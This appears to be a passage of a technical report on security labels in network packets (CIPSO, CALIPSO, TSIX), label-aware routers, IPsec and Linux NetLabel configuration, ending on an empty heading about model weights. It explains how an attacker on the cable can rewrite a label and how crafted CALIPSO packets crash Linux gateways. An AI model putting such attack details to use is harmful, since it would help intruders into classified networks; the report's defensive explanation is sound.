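Digital shipped a Trusted NFS based on the draft, but its security features worked only with similar trusted systems. For ordinary NFS servers, the administrator assigned one set of attributes to the whole file system. SGI supported NFS version 3 and sent access control lists through a separate extension. On a mixed network, a user could therefore log in to another vendor's machine with the right identity and label, but every file on a shared disk might have the same label.

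TSIX was most useful for identity and sensitivity labels. It let packets carry user and audit IDs, removed the size limit on labels, and let two systems number their levels differently. SGI still supported it in November 2003, when the *Trusted IRIX/CMW Security Features User's Guide* (Zurschmeide, Johnson and Schultz, 2003) described it as the standard for working with other vendors' systems. Yet little in SGI's instructions for mixed networks is specific to TSIX. Apart from choosing a default integrity label, administrators should give every machine the same domain of interpretation and label table, as they would for CIPSO. SGI considered the other possibilities "too numerous to document".

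## Getting labels across routers and protecting them from forgery

Routers can't read TSIX attributes, so they can enforce the label rules only if the IP header also has a label. But many routers process packets slowly or drop them if that header contains anything unusual. Anyone who controls a cable or a router between the two hosts can also rewrite a label in the header.

### What a label-aware router does

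An ordinary router reads a packet's destination address and picks the interface that leads there. A label-aware router also has a range of permitted labels for each interface, like the ranges that hosts apply to their ports. StJohns and colleagues put its work in this order:

1. The router checks that it knows the label's domain of interpretation (DOI) and that the incoming interface permits it.
2. It tests the label against the range of the incoming interface.
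3. It chooses the outgoing interface from the destination address, as any router would.
4. It tests the label against the range of the outgoing interface, then forwards the packet or drops it.

Suppose the incoming interface permits levels 2 to 5 and the outgoing one only levels 2 to 4. A level 5 packet passes step 2 but fails step 4. The router drops it even if the destination host could hold level 5 data, because people with access to the outgoing wire may be cleared only for level 4.

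Routers ignore the label when they choose a route in step 3. Kent wanted routing protocols to carry label information so that routers could pick a path with enough protection. Eighteen years later, StJohns and colleagues reported that existing label-aware routers still did not use labels when choosing paths. If the shortest path to host B crosses a level 4 link, the router picks that path and drops a level 5 packet, even if a longer path permits level 5. Administrators therefore have to give every path a wide enough range, including backup paths used only after a failure.

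Kent also described a stricter device, the trusted intermediary, which has a record of the approved levels of individual hosts. It rejects a Top Secret packet from a host approved only for Secret, even if its own interface permits both levels.

Single-level hosts can't write labels, so the router next to them must label their packets. It inserts the highest label assigned to the sending host, if one is configured, and otherwise the highest label its interface permits. Suppose a PC holds only Confidential data but the interface permits up to Secret. Unless the PC's label is in the router's configuration, the router labels the PC's packets Secret, and a Confidential process on host B never receives them because the labels don't match. A lower default would be worse, since it could release Secret data from another host on the same interface.

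In the other direction, the last router before a single-level host checks that the destination subnetwork permits the label, and may then remove it if local policy explicitly allows. A host that doesn't support CALIPSO, the IPv6 label option, is supposed to skip it, but StJohns and colleagues found that some IPv6 systems had bugs that their users couldn't fix. Removing the label let users keep those systems.

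A label-aware router can run ordinary router software with an added access list for each interface, and doesn't need a multilevel operating system. Many Cisco routers have filtered packets by RIPSO label since the early 1990s, according to Gont and colleagues. No such products exist for CIPSO, so a network that uses it has to enforce labels at the hosts or at multilevel computers acting as gateways.

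### Why options slow a router down

Until about 1995, most routers used one general-purpose processor for everything, including forwarding packets, running the routing protocols and answering administrators. Gont and colleagues describe how newer routers came to forward packets in specialized chips. Engineers call the route through these chips the fast path and the route through the processor the slow path.

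Forwarding chips work best when every field is in a fixed position. An IPv4 header longer than 20 octets has options, and their number, order and length can vary. In a mailing-list thread, *IP options over e2e path*, one participant argued that a router could easily ignore options on the fast path. Another replied that routers typically treat any packet with options as an exception and process it only when the processor has no more important work. Some routers can be set to ignore options, but a router that enforces labels can't ignore the label option.

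An attacker can also flood the slow path with packets that carry options. This can overload the processor that runs the routing protocols, and the whole router may fail, so many operators prefer to drop such packets.

CIPSO is especially hard to implement in a chip. The router must step through any earlier options to find the CIPSO option, read its tag type, and then decode a bitmap, a list or a set of ranges before it can compare anything. StJohns and colleagues point out that complex formats need significantly more circuitry, and that typical Ethernet speeds rose from 10 megabits to 1 gigabit per second while CIPSO was in use.

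### How many packets with options get through

Medina, Allman and Floyd (2005), in *Measuring the Evolution of Transport Protocols in the Internet*, tested 84,394 web servers in early 2004. When they put an unknown IP option in the packet that opens a connection, they failed to connect to more than 70% of the servers. Adding the option to a connection already in progress broke 44% of connections, compared with about 6% when they added no option. They counted a connection as broken if no data moved for at least 12 seconds.

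*The Record Route Option is an Option!* (Goodchild, Chiu and colleagues, 2017) reports much higher acceptance, but for pings, the small messages that test whether a machine is reachable. Of 394,644 addresses that answered ordinary pings, 75% also answered pings with an option that asks each router to write its address into the packet. The paper also describes a 2005 study in which 46% of the paths between machines on a research network dropped packets with options. On 91% of those paths, the loss occurred in the sender's or the receiver's own network, so an organization that runs both end networks could prevent most of it.

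A label has to travel with all kinds of traffic, but pings can arrive with their IP options intact when other traffic doesn't. In *Framework for evaluating TCP/IP extensions in communication protocols*, Mantu, Chiroiu and Țăpuș (2024) sent eight kinds of traffic between their own server and 20 virtual machines rented from four cloud providers. Machines at Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure received no packets with IP options intact, those at Amazon received about 3%, and those at DigitalOcean about 5 to 6%. Only pings got through with IP options intact, and they were one of the eight kinds of traffic, so the highest possible figure was 12.5%. TCP options, which come later in the packet, arrived every time.

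In a test of more than 50,000 connections, Mantu and colleagues also saw three cases in which a Google server received the packet with its option removed. For a labeled packet, losing the option is more dangerous than losing the whole packet, but it was very rare.

None of these three teams tested the security options, but a device that drops every packet with an option will drop labeled ones too. *Explainable Rule Mining of IPv6 Extension-Header Presence Patterns from Paired-Vantage Captures* (2026) describes the equivalent loss in IPv6 as "fail-closed". For labeled packets, this means that data that fails to arrive doesn't leak.

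IPv6 has no 40-octet limit on options. It puts optional fields in extension headers between the main header and the data, and routers along the path have to examine only the hop-by-hop options header. Packets with these headers also get lost on the public Internet. APNIC Labs, the research group of the Asia-Pacific address registry, reproduces results from RFC 7872, in which 41% and 45% of packets with hop-by-hop options were lost on the way to two sets of well-known sites. Results since then have varied widely. *MPLS Network Actions* (2024) cites a measurement in which the share of packets that got through fell by half when the extension header reached 64 octets. A 2026 IETF Internet-Draft lists five studies that all found higher losses for packets with extension headers, but finds that nobody yet has a full picture across header types and networks.

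### Advice on filtering the security options

These losses matter even though labeled packets are not supposed to be on the public Internet, because closed networks generally use the same commercial routers and firewalls as everyone else. Since a device can't determine which kind of network it is in, Gont and colleagues recommend that routers and firewalls, by default, neither remove options of types 130, 133 and 134 nor drop packets for carrying them. Losing a label causes failures on a network that needs it, and keeping it does no harm elsewhere. If an administrator knows that a network doesn't use the RIPSO options, the device may drop them.

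The advice is that devices should be able to drop packets based on the values in a RIPSO option, but only on the presence of a CIPSO option, because CIPSO's variable format makes finer filtering impractical. For all three types, devices should be able to count the labeled packets on each interface. A count above zero on an external link would show an administrator that labeled traffic was escaping.

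For several other options, the recommended default is to drop the packet. One of them is source routing, which lets a sender dictate the packet's path and can help an attacker get around firewall rules. But some devices must accept all options or none, so an administrator who lets labels through on them must also let source routing through. The IETF's history page for Gont and colleagues' 2014 document lists no replacement, so its advice still stands.

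### CALIPSO, the label option for IPv6

CALIPSO grew out of a draft called "Son of IPSO" that StJohns wrote around 1992, the year of the CIPSO draft. It keeps CIPSO's main ideas (a DOI number and a level from 0 to 255) but has only one format for categories. The label always goes in the hop-by-hop options header, where every router can find it.

This is the label from the earlier examples, with DOI 3, level 5 and categories 0, 9 and 200, in a packet that carries TCP:

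```
06 04                next header is TCP, this header is 40 octets long
07 24                option type 7, length 36
00 00 00 03          DOI 3
07 05 xx xx          seven words of bitmap, level 5, checksum
80 40                categories 0 and 9
00 (23 times)        categories 16 to 199, all absent
80 00 00             category 200, then zeros to fill the last word
```

The bitmap's size is counted in words of four octets. The length field excludes the type and length octets and can hold at most 255, which leaves room for 61 words, or 1,952 categories, compared with 240 in CIPSO's bitmap. The label with 16 scattered categories, which no standard CIPSO tag could hold, fits in ten words.

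A bitmap can take much more space than a list. A packet in which only category 1,900 applies needs a bitmap of 240 octets, almost all zeros, whereas a CIPSO list would use two octets for each category listed. StJohns and colleagues suggest that an organization with very many categories could divide them between two DOIs so that each packet needs a shorter bitmap.

In return, a router can test a label without understanding it. It needs only the lowest and highest permitted levels and two bitmaps for each interface. It compares the levels as ordinary numbers and checks the categories with two logical operations:

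minimum AND NOT packet = 0

packet AND NOT maximum = 0

Together they form the same category test that hosts apply to their ports. They also work for release markings, in which a 0 means that a group may have the data. In an example from StJohns and colleagues, an interface has a minimum of 0101 (releasable to groups A and C out of four) and a maximum of 1111 (releasable to no one). A packet marked 0101 passes, but one marked 0000, which all four groups may see, fails because it lacks two bits of the minimum. The router doesn't need to distinguish category bits from release markings.

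CALIPSO also has its own 16-bit checksum, which covers the whole option. If a bit flips in the sender's memory after the sender computes this checksum, the receiver drops the packet, whereas a CIPSO receiver might accept the wrong level. The checksum does not protect against deliberate changes, because an attacker can compute a new one.

The first two bits of the option's type number are set so that any device that doesn't recognize CALIPSO skips the option and continues processing the packet. This lets a network include older routers, but those routers don't check labels. If one of them is the only link between a Secret network and an Unclassified one, it forwards Secret packets to the Unclassified side. Every boundary between networks with different label ranges therefore needs a device that enforces labels.

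CALIPSO met resistance in the IETF, mainly because it used a hop-by-hop option. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves the IETF's documents, first considered it for the standards track but, after objections, published the specification as Informational, which doesn't make it a standard. According to the IESG's *Document Action* (2009), nobody had yet implemented the specification, although a proprietary IPv6 label had been in use for several years. The IESG attached a warning that hop-by-hop options are problematic in general use and that it discourages new ones. It accepted this one for closed networks only and called it "unsuitable for use and ineffective on the global public Internet".

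Two closed sites can still exchange labeled packets across the Internet if they encrypt each whole packet, including its label, and put it inside an ordinary unlabeled packet. The outer packet then has no label option that might cause routers along the way to drop it.

### The guarded network

The IESG's restriction is about safety as well as delivery. A plain CIPSO label has no protection against deliberate changes. Weidner (2006), in *Re*, explained to a mailing list of engineers preparing Linux for a security evaluation that CIPSO needs a trusted network because it neither encrypts nor authenticates. Kent similarly warned that RIPSO's only integrity protection in transit was the IP checksum, and that packets crossing hostile networks needed more.

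Altering a label takes little skill. Suppose a packet from host A has the CIPSO label (5, {0, 9}). An attacker with access to the cable can change the level octet from 05 to 02, recalculate the header checksum and send the packet on. Every later check then uses the false label. If host B runs a level 2 process with the same two categories, B can deliver level 5 data to it. The attacker could already read the packet on the cable, so the change mainly helps an accomplice at level 2 who has no access to the cable.

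An attacker can also benefit from forging a higher label. A machine that sends packets with A's address and the label Secret {R&D} can give false data to a Secret process or send commands to a server that trusts Secret clients. An attacker who has taken over A's kernel needs no access to the cable, since the kernel writes the labels.

The designers relied on physical security and vetting to keep such people away. At typical sites, according to StJohns and colleagues, all the computers are in a secure room or building "protected by guards with guns", and equipment that enters usually stays. Administrators have often removed or disabled the USB ports. Everyone with access to an unencrypted cable has clearance for all the unencrypted data on it. StJohns and colleagues knew of no multilevel network that used a commercial firewall, because operators saw no outside threat to block.

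An unprotected label is a reasonable choice on such a network. Its main purpose is to stop uncompromised machines from mixing data by mistake and ordinary programs from moving data to lower labels. It works less well against a disloyal cleared employee, or an attacker who gets malicious software into the building through an approved update, because these attacks start inside the only barrier.

### Authenticating the label

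IPsec, the Internet's standard set of protocols for protecting IP packets, can detect a changed label. Its Authentication Header contains a value that the sender computes from a secret key and the contents of the packet, including the parts of the IP header that should not change in transit. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. If an attacker has changed one bit of the label, the two values differ and the receiver discards the packet. The calculation covers the three IPv4 security options and CALIPSO. Because it covers the packet's data along with the label, an attacker can't move a valid label from one packet to another.

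The other main part of IPsec, the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP), can encrypt data or only authenticate it. In its ordinary form it protects only what comes after the IP header and its options, so an attacker could change a packet's label without the receiver noticing. StJohns and colleagues therefore require every CALIPSO system to support the Authentication Header, though the administrator decides whether to turn it on.

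The Authentication Header conflicts with much of what label-aware routers do, because it prevents them from inserting or removing labels in transit and prevents gateways from translating them. If policy requires such a change, the router has to drop the packet. Two multilevel hosts in one DOI can use authenticated labels end to end, but a single-level PC that depends on a router to label its packets can't.

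Routers also need a key to verify labels. With a shared secret key, any router that can verify a label can also forge one, so everyone has to trust every router that holds the key. Public-key signatures avoid this, because a router can verify them with a key that can't produce them. However, they take much more computation, which a router would need to do for every packet. A router without a key can still check labels against its ranges, but it can't detect a forged label, so the packet may cross a link that should not have carried it before the destination detects the forgery.

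### Labeled IPsec

Labeled IPsec removes the label from the packet altogether. Before two hosts can use IPsec they agree on a security association, a set of keys and rules for traffic in one direction. In labeled IPsec, each association also has a sensitivity label:

1. A process on host A with the label Secret {R&D} opens a connection to host B.
2. A looks for an existing association with B that has this label. If it finds none, it proposes one.
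3. B checks whether its policy allows this label for traffic from A, and accepts or refuses.
4. A encrypts the packets with the association's key and writes the association's number in each one.
5. B uses the number to look up the key and the label, decrypts the data and applies its access rules.

This is the implicit label by choice of key from the start of the report, now set up by negotiation. The packets have no IP option, so the label is not limited to 40 octets and firewalls do not drop the packets for carrying an option. If an attacker changes the association's number, B uses the wrong key and the packet fails its check.

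To negotiate an association, hosts need a common way to propose its label. RFC 2407, an early key-exchange specification, had one that was compatible with the RIPSO options. The IETF replaced that specification with version 2 of the Internet Key Exchange protocol, which had no standard field for a label until RFC 9478 appeared in 2023. RFC 9478 adds the label to the "traffic selectors", the list of addresses and ports that describes what an association may carry. If the responder doesn't accept the proposed label, the hosts don't create the association.

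RFC 9478 treats the label as a string of octets with no defined structure. Two products can follow it and still interpret the octets differently, so their administrators need a shared table, just as they do with CIPSO. A more immediate obstacle, Weidner wrote in 2006, was that labeled IPsec suited hostile networks but did not work with the multilevel systems already in use. Weidner concluded that Linux needed both methods, and that either could pass the evaluation with suitable restrictions on the network around it.

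| | Plain CALIPSO | CALIPSO with the Authentication Header | Labeled IPsec with encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver detects tampering | no | yes | yes |
| Eavesdroppers can read the data | yes | yes | no |
| Label-aware routers can read the label | yes | yes | no |
| Routers can add or translate a label | yes | no | no |

Labeled IPsec also needs more memory and more setup than putting a label in each packet. Each pair of hosts needs a separate association for each label in each direction. If ten hosts all communicate with one another at eight labels, the 45 pairs need 45 × 8 × 2 = 720 associations, and each host takes part in 144 of them. A server that changes labels from one message to the next also has to switch associations, whereas with CIPSO it would only have to write a different option.

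A network can combine the two methods, using a CALIPSO option for the routers and a labeled association for the hosts. StJohns and colleagues require both labels to have the same meaning, unless the packet travels encrypted inside another packet, when local policy may allow the outer label to differ. An encrypted Secret packet can then cross an Unclassified network, because its contents are unreadable there.

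### Checking the machine that sets the label

A valid authentication value proves that someone with the right key set the label and that nobody has changed it since, but the label may still be wrong. If a user on host A saves a Secret report in an Unclassified file, A will authenticate the Unclassified label and B will accept it. Encryption doesn't protect the data once B has decrypted it. A faulty or compromised kernel on B can then hand the data to any process, whatever the label.

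Multilevel networks have traditionally dealt with this through accreditation, in which officials examine a system before it may connect. But accreditation describes the machine as it was on the day of the inspection. Remote attestation lets another computer check more recent evidence. It usually relies on a security chip that is separate from the main processor. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next piece before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip can't overwrite its record with a chosen value. It can only mix in each new hash:

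new record = hash(old record, hash of the next component)

The final record depends on every component and on their order, so a modified kernel leaves a different record from the approved one. To check host A, host B sends it a random number. A's chip signs the number together with the record, using a key that never leaves the chip. B verifies the signature and compares the record with a list of approved values. The random number prevents A from replaying an answer it gave before an attacker changed its software.

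For labeled networking, the hashes have to cover the DOI table and the access rules as well as the kernel, because an approved kernel with the wrong DOI table will send Secret data with another level's number. The hosts also have to tie the attestation to their IPsec keys. Otherwise, a compromised machine could pass B's random number to a healthy machine, return that machine's answer as its own, and then set up the labeled association itself.

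Even then, attestation identifies the software that A loaded but provides little evidence of its quality. An attacker could use a bug in an approved kernel to take control after startup without changing the chip's record. Every legitimate update does change the record, so B will refuse a properly patched A until somebody adds the new values to the approved list.

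## Configuring CIPSO on Linux and testing it against another system

Two Linux virtual machines are enough for a first test of CIPSO and for seeing its labels in real packets. NetLabel, part of the standard Linux kernel, reads and writes the label options. It gets the labels from a security module, usually SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux), which enforces mandatory access control on the local machine.

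### Why Linux has CIPSO

Paul Moore, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, posted the first version of the code in May 2006. According to Moore (2006), in *[RFC 0/4] NetLabel*, Linux needed the code to interoperate with existing trusted operating systems such as Trusted Solaris. The patch added more than 7,000 lines. Kernel developers had already rejected at least one earlier attempt at CIPSO.

Stephen Hemminger asked whether netfilter, the kernel's firewall framework, could do the job. Moore doubted it, because CIPSO makes packets longer and netfilter seemed to get them too late to lengthen them. James Morris wanted the code to have no effect on networking when it was switched off. He also questioned the need to check the label on every fragment of a packet, since only a misbehaving trusted system could send fragments with the wrong labels. Mikel Matthews of Argus, one of the vendors in TSIG,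 would have dropped such fragments.

David Miller, who maintained the networking code, would have preferred to keep CIPSO out of the kernel. Linux already had labeled IPsec, and Miller expected users to move to it, after which somebody would still have to maintain the CIPSO code. Moore replied that no other operating system supported Linux's labeled IPsec and that other vendors had little reason to add it. Customers who needed to connect Linux to their existing trusted systems had told him they needed CIPSO.

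Moore tested an intermediate version of NetLabel against Trusted Solaris and HP-UX CMW, Hewlett-Packard's multilevel system. Moore (2006), in *[RFC 0/7] Updated NetLabel patch*, replies to Weidner, who had followed the instructions and found that one of the configuration commands failed. NetLabel became part of Linux 2.6.19 that autumn, at first with a single CIPSO tag type, as Edge (2006) reported in *Netlabel*.

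Miller was right about the maintenance. The change history of the Linux kernel's main CIPSO file, *cipso_ipv4.c*, runs to February 2026, and many of the changes fix bugs or adapt the code to changes elsewhere in the kernel.

### Setting up two hosts

Suppose host A has the address 10.0.0.1, host B has 10.0.0.2, and both run SELinux. The commands below are for A and follow the syntax in Debian's manual page for the configuration tool, *netlabelctl*. B needs the same commands with A's address. Many older examples use `cipsov4` where the manual now has `cipso`.

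The administrator first defines a domain of interpretation (DOI):

```
netlabelctl cipso add pass doi:3 tags:1
```

The `pass` keyword makes NetLabel send SELinux's level and category numbers unchanged. For example, it sends `s5:c0,c9,c200` as level 5 with categories 0, 9 and 200.

The kernel uses the first listed tag that can hold the label. It therefore sends this label as a bitmap with `tags:1,2,5`, even though a list would be shorter, and as a list with `tags:2,1`. For a first test against another maker's system, tag 1 alone is the safest choice because it is the only tag every CIPSO system must support.

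Debian's version of the tool's manual calls tag 1 the "permissive bitmap", but the source code that CentOS distributes prints it as "restricted bitmap". In that code, the permissive bitmap is tag 6, the number FIPS 188 gave to release markings.

If the other system numbers its labels differently, the administrator replaces `pass` with `trans` and enters a translation table. For example, a Linux host that uses s0 to s3 could join SGI's group A, which numbers its four military levels 0, 10, 20 and 30:

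```
netlabelctl cipso add trans doi:3 tags:1 levels:0=0,1=10,2=20,3=30 categories:0=0,1=1
```

The local number comes before each equals sign and the number in the packet comes after it. NetLabel reverses the translation for incoming packets. Every level and category in use needs an entry, so under this table a process at s4 could not open a labeled connection, and the host would refuse a packet with category 2.

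A Linux host can have only one table for each DOI number. If groups A and B both send DOI 3, as Trusted IRIX machines must, one Linux host cannot translate correctly for both.

Next, the administrator decides which destinations get labels:

```
netlabelctl map del default    # remove the built-in rule
netlabelctl map add default address:0.0.0.0/0 protocol:unlbl    # send IPv4 packets without labels
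netlabelctl map add default address:::/0 protocol:unlbl    # do the same for IPv6
netlabelctl map add default address:10.0.0.2 protocol:cipso,3    # but label packets to host B
```
A rule can also apply to a single SELinux domain, roughly one kind of program, so an administrator could label only the traffic of `ping`.

A mistake here can cut the machine off from the network, and AlmaLinux's sample configuration includes a warning about this. These commands are safer to type at the machine's console than over a remote login.

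Computers that can't write labels need a fallback label, which is Linux's name for an implicit label. Moore (2008), in *Introduction to Labeled Networking on Linux*, shows how to assign one to a whole network. For the addresses from 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255, the command is:

```
netlabelctl unlbl add interface:eth0 address:10.0.1.0/24 label:system_u:object_r:netlabel_peer_t:s0
```

SELinux then treats unlabeled packets that arrive through eth0 from those addresses as s0. Linux accepts unlabeled traffic by default, even from addresses with no fallback label. The command `netlabelctl unlbl accept off` turns this off.

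These settings exist only in the running kernel. To keep them, the administrator puts the commands in `/etc/netlabel.rules`, one per line, without the `netlabelctl` prefix. ManKier's *netlabel-config* documents a script that loads this file or resets NetLabel to its defaults.

SELinux's policy, not these commands, sets the minimum and maximum label for a port. According to Moore's 2008 slides, SELinux can check whether traffic with a given label may enter through the interface, whether it may come from the source address, and whether the receiving socket (the program's end of the connection) may accept it. SELinux turns these checks on only when the configuration needs them. A correct CIPSO setup can therefore send labels without restricting which labels each network may carry.

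### Confirming the label with a packet capture

A successful connection doesn't show that the packets had labels, because an unlabeled connection would also succeed by default. The administrator has to look at the packets. This command prints only IPv4 packets that have options:

```
tcpdump -n -x 'ip[0] & 0xf != 5'
```

An IPv4 packet without options begins with the octet 45, which stands for version 4 and a header of five four-octet words. With the 36-octet bitmap, the header is 56 octets long, or 14 words, so the packet begins with 4E. The label option starts at the 21st octet:

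```
86 24 00 00 00 03 01 1E 00 05 80 40 ...
```

The octets 00 00 00 03 are the DOI and 05 is the level. With Fedora's default SELinux policy, the level octet is always 00 because the policy has only the level s0. Testing several levels requires SELinux's multilevel policy.

Mosnacek (2024), in *Re: [PATCH 2/2] cipso*, describes a larger test with three Fedora 39 virtual machines. Mosnacek, who works on SELinux at Red Hat, put a router, R, between A and B. A and R used CIPSO with DOI 16 and tag 5, and B had no NetLabel configuration. R was meant to remove the label from packets going to B and add one to packets coming back.

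| Link | Options before the fix | Options after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| A to R | CIPSO | CIPSO |
| R to B | padding | none |
| B to R | none | none |
| R to A | CIPSO | CIPSO |

Before the fix, R overwrote the label with "no operation" octets, which still take up option space. A router that handles all packets with options on its slow path would still have slowed or dropped these packets. After the fix, R removed the option and shortened the header.

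TCP connections worked in both directions with and without the fix. But Mosnacek ignored the contents of the labels and ran SELinux on A and R in permissive mode, which logs violations without blocking them. The test showed that Linux could add and remove the option along the path, but not that it could keep Secret data from an Unclassified process. To test that, an administrator has to set SELinux to enforcing mode and try at least one connection that should fail.

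All three machines also ran Linux. Moore, who maintains NetLabel, asked for a test with at least one other operating system as the client, because operating systems handle packets differently and the fix changed the header's size in transit. When asked earlier, Mosnacek had said that a FreeBSD machine would not fit easily into the automated setup and that the other candidates were proprietary. The kernel's change history dates the fix to 14 June 2024, three days after Moore repeated the request.

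### What the other host doesn't receive

A full SELinux label has four parts: a user, a role, a type and a range of sensitivity labels. A program on host A might have this one:

```
staff_u:staff_r:staff_t:s5:c0,c9,c200
```

CIPSO carries only the last part, s5:c0,c9,c200. Losing the type matters most, because most SELinux rules depend on it. On A, SELinux can allow a backup program to read a file and forbid a web browser at the same level from reading it. If both programs connect to B, B receives the same label from each and can't tell them apart. Edge explains that B labels the connection using the CIPSO tag and the listening program's label.

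CIPSO also drops the clearance from a range. SELinux writes s0-s2:c0.c1023 for a process that works at s0 and has a clearance of s2 with categories 0 to 1,023. CIPSO has one field for the level, so B receives only s0. TSIX could send the clearance as a separate attribute.

The tags the administrator has allowed determine whether a label's categories can be sent. The label s5:c0.c1023 has 1,024 consecutive categories, so the range tag can hold it in 12 octets. A host with only `tags:1` or `tags:2` can't send it. The label with 16 scattered categories fails with any setting.

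According to Debian's manual, when a category set is too large to fit, the operation that needed the label fails, usually when the program creates its socket. Not shortening the set protects the data, but the user sees a network error from a program that may have worked earlier at a different label.

### Loopback, labeled IPsec and Smack

Moore told Miller in 2006 that CIPSO would later carry the full SELinux label. NetLabel can now do this, but only over loopback, the internal connection that programs on one machine use to communicate with each other. The configuration type is called `local`:

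```
netlabelctl cipso add local doi:9999
netlabelctl map add default address:127.0.0.1 protocol:cipso,9999
```

The number 9999 comes from a sample file that CentOS distributes. The packets use Linux's private tag, 128, which holds the kernel's internal number for the label. Another machine's kernel would have a different list of numbers, so the method can't work between hosts.

Labeled IPsec, which attaches the label to an encrypted association, carries the full SELinux label between machines. In 2008 Moore described it as limited to SELinux systems because the key exchange needed SELinux-specific extensions. It also conflicted with a feature that routers use to signal congestion, and it was slow and troublesome over loopback. Even with the standard label field in RFC 9478, a system without SELinux's types would need a rule for interpreting SELinux labels.

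| | CIPSO between hosts | CIPSO over loopback | Labeled IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, role and type | no | yes | yes |
| Clearance | no | yes | yes |
| Any set of categories | only if a tag fits | yes | yes |
| Use with other operating systems | yes, with matching settings | no | SELinux only, as of 2008 |

An administrator can use CIPSO and labeled IPsec together. SELinux then requires the labels from both to be equivalent, and otherwise refuses the traffic.

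Smack, a simpler Linux security module, uses plain names as labels, with no built-in levels or categories, so it encodes each name in the CIPSO option's level and category fields. Another Smack machine can turn those numbers back into the name. A Trusted Solaris machine would receive a valid level and set of categories, but they would have no meaning there unless the administrators had agreed on a mapping table.

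Smack also checked less traffic than SELinux when Moore compared them in 2008. It checked whether incoming data was allowed to reach the receiving socket, but it applied no access control to outgoing packets and did not label or check forwarded packets. A Smack machine of that period could therefore be an end host on a labeled network but not a label-aware router.

### Connecting Linux to another maker's system

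Moore's 2008 slides list Trusted Solaris, HP-UX CMW "and others" as systems that Linux could exchange CIPSO labels with. Those products have since changed or been replaced, so a successful test in 2006 is weak evidence about a current release. Before planning a mixed network, an administrator should check the documentation for the exact release and then capture packets in both directions.

A cautious first test would use DOI 3, tag 1, levels 0 to 15 and categories 0 to 127. These settings fit SELinux's usual multilevel policy, which has 16 levels and 1,024 categories, and stay within the limits of the older Trusted IRIX and Trusted Solaris. Both machines also need the same label table, because `pass` will send level 5 even if the other system uses 5 for something else.

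The first connection should use plain level 0 with no categories, if both sites use that level. If it works, the administrator can add one category, then a higher level, then a label that the receiver ought to refuse. Changing one thing at a time matters because a labeled network often gives no error message, and very different faults can all appear as a timeout:

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
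|---|---|---|
| The program fails at once and no packet leaves A | No allowed tag can hold the categories, or part of the label has no translation | Retry with no categories, then run `netlabelctl -p cipso list` |
| Labeled packets reach B, but every connection times out | B doesn't know the DOI or doesn't accept the tag | Compare the DOI and tag in the capture with B's settings |
| Connections work at some labels and time out at others | The label is out of range or differs from the receiving program's label | Retry at a label that B permits, and read B's audit log |
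| Labeled packets leave A but never reach B, while unlabeled ones arrive | A router or firewall drops packets with options | Capture packets on each side of every device on the path |
| Packets leave A without a label | The destination is mapped to `unlbl` | Run `netlabelctl -p map list` |
| Packets leave A with a label and reach B without one | A device on the path removed the option | Capture packets on each side of every device on the path |
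| The data arrives, but the wrong people can read it | Both hosts use the same DOI number with different tables | Compare the name of each level and category on both hosts |

The last fault is the most dangerous because nothing fails. A packet capture also looks correct, since it shows the octets A meant to send.

A host with no labels configured can also cause timeouts. Moore (2006) explains in *NetLabel CIPSO/IPv4 Protocol Engine* that the kernel validates every CIPSO option it finds, and that an option with an unknown DOI fails. An ordinary Linux machine with NetLabel in its kernel but no DOI defined will therefore reject labeled packets. The sender should map that machine's address to `unlbl`, or a router such as Mosnacek's R should remove the option on the way.

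### Flaws in the code that reads labels

The kernel has to parse a label before it can decide whether to trust the packet, so a mistake in the parser can expose the machine to anyone who can send it a packet. Developers fixed an endless loop and an out-of-bounds read in the CIPSO file in 2017, made its parsing more defensive in 2018, and fixed further memory errors in 2019, including the one Nazarov reported.

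Several of the flaws that developers fixed in 2025 and early 2026 were in CALIPSO, the IPv6 option, which Linux has supported since version 4.8. These three could crash the kernel:

| Flaw | What triggered it | Fixed in Linux 6.6 and 6.12 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22063 | A program used an IPv4 socket to connect to an IPv6 address | 6.6.87 and 6.12.23 |
| CVE-2025-38181 | A server under a flood of connection requests tried to label its reply | 6.6.95 and 6.12.35 |
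| CVE-2025-71085 | The kernel replaced a long CALIPSO option with a much shorter one | 6.6.120 and 6.12.64 |

NVD's *CVE-2025-22063* describes the first crash. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-38147*, the underlying mistake was that NetLabel did not check whether the address a program supplied matched the type of its socket.

CVE-2025-38181 involves SYN cookies, which let a server flooded with connection requests answer them without storing a record of each one. CALIPSO needed that record to label the reply. An unlabeled reply would have bypassed the security module, so the developers made the connection fail instead. New clients connecting to a CALIPSO server during a flood will now time out. OSV's *CVE-2025-38181* (2025) includes the developers' reasoning that "no one has stumbled on the bug for 9 years", so CALIPSO users would not miss SYN cookies. The bug going unnoticed for that long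 also suggests that very few people run CALIPSO on Linux.

CVE-2025-71085 is the most serious of the three for a labeled network because an attacker can trigger it from another machine. GCVE (2026), a public record of vulnerabilities, rates it 7.5 out of 10. On a Linux gateway that forwards IPv6 packets and rewrites their CALIPSO labels, one crafted packet can crash the kernel, and the sender needs no account on the machine. CALIPSO's checksum doesn't stop such a packet. The record also lists several Siemens industrial controllers as affected, but the crash requires CALIPSO to be configured.

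Linux's CIPSO code had the same pattern, but the crash could not happen there. IPv4 options, whose 40-octet limit had caused so much trouble for CIPSO's designers, are too short to produce the bad value, as Will Rosenberg explained in a precautionary patch. The developers changed the CIPSO code anyway in January 2026.

That May, Tang (2026), in *[PATCH net v2 0/4] net*, reported a problem that could affect access decisions as well as crash a machine. The kernel checks an option's length when the packet arrives, then reads the length again when it extracts the label. In between, a firewall rule can rewrite the packet with a larger length. On some systems, an ordinary user can create such a rule inside a private network environment. For CALIPSO, the kernel could then read about 232 octets past the end of valid memory and treat whatever it found as categories, which SELinux would compare as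 if they had come from the sender. CIPSO had a similar flaw, which could also affect Smack.

Tang's first patches caught the bad length but then treated the packet as unlabeled. The kernel could then have given a tampered packet the fallback label for its source address, which the receiving program might accept. At Moore's request, the revised patches reject the packet. On 2 June, Moore (2026), in *[PATCH net v2 4/4] netlabel* asked for a further change to the CIPSO patch, so an administrator who relies on CIPSO should check that the kernel in use has the final version.

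Red Hat recorded another NetLabel flaw that month, in the code that sets fallback labels. According to *CVE-2026-53238 kernel* (2026), a configuration request could supply an address mask that was too short, and the kernel would read past its end. Red Hat rated it medium severity.

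## What carrying labels would require when model weights move between cluster nodes

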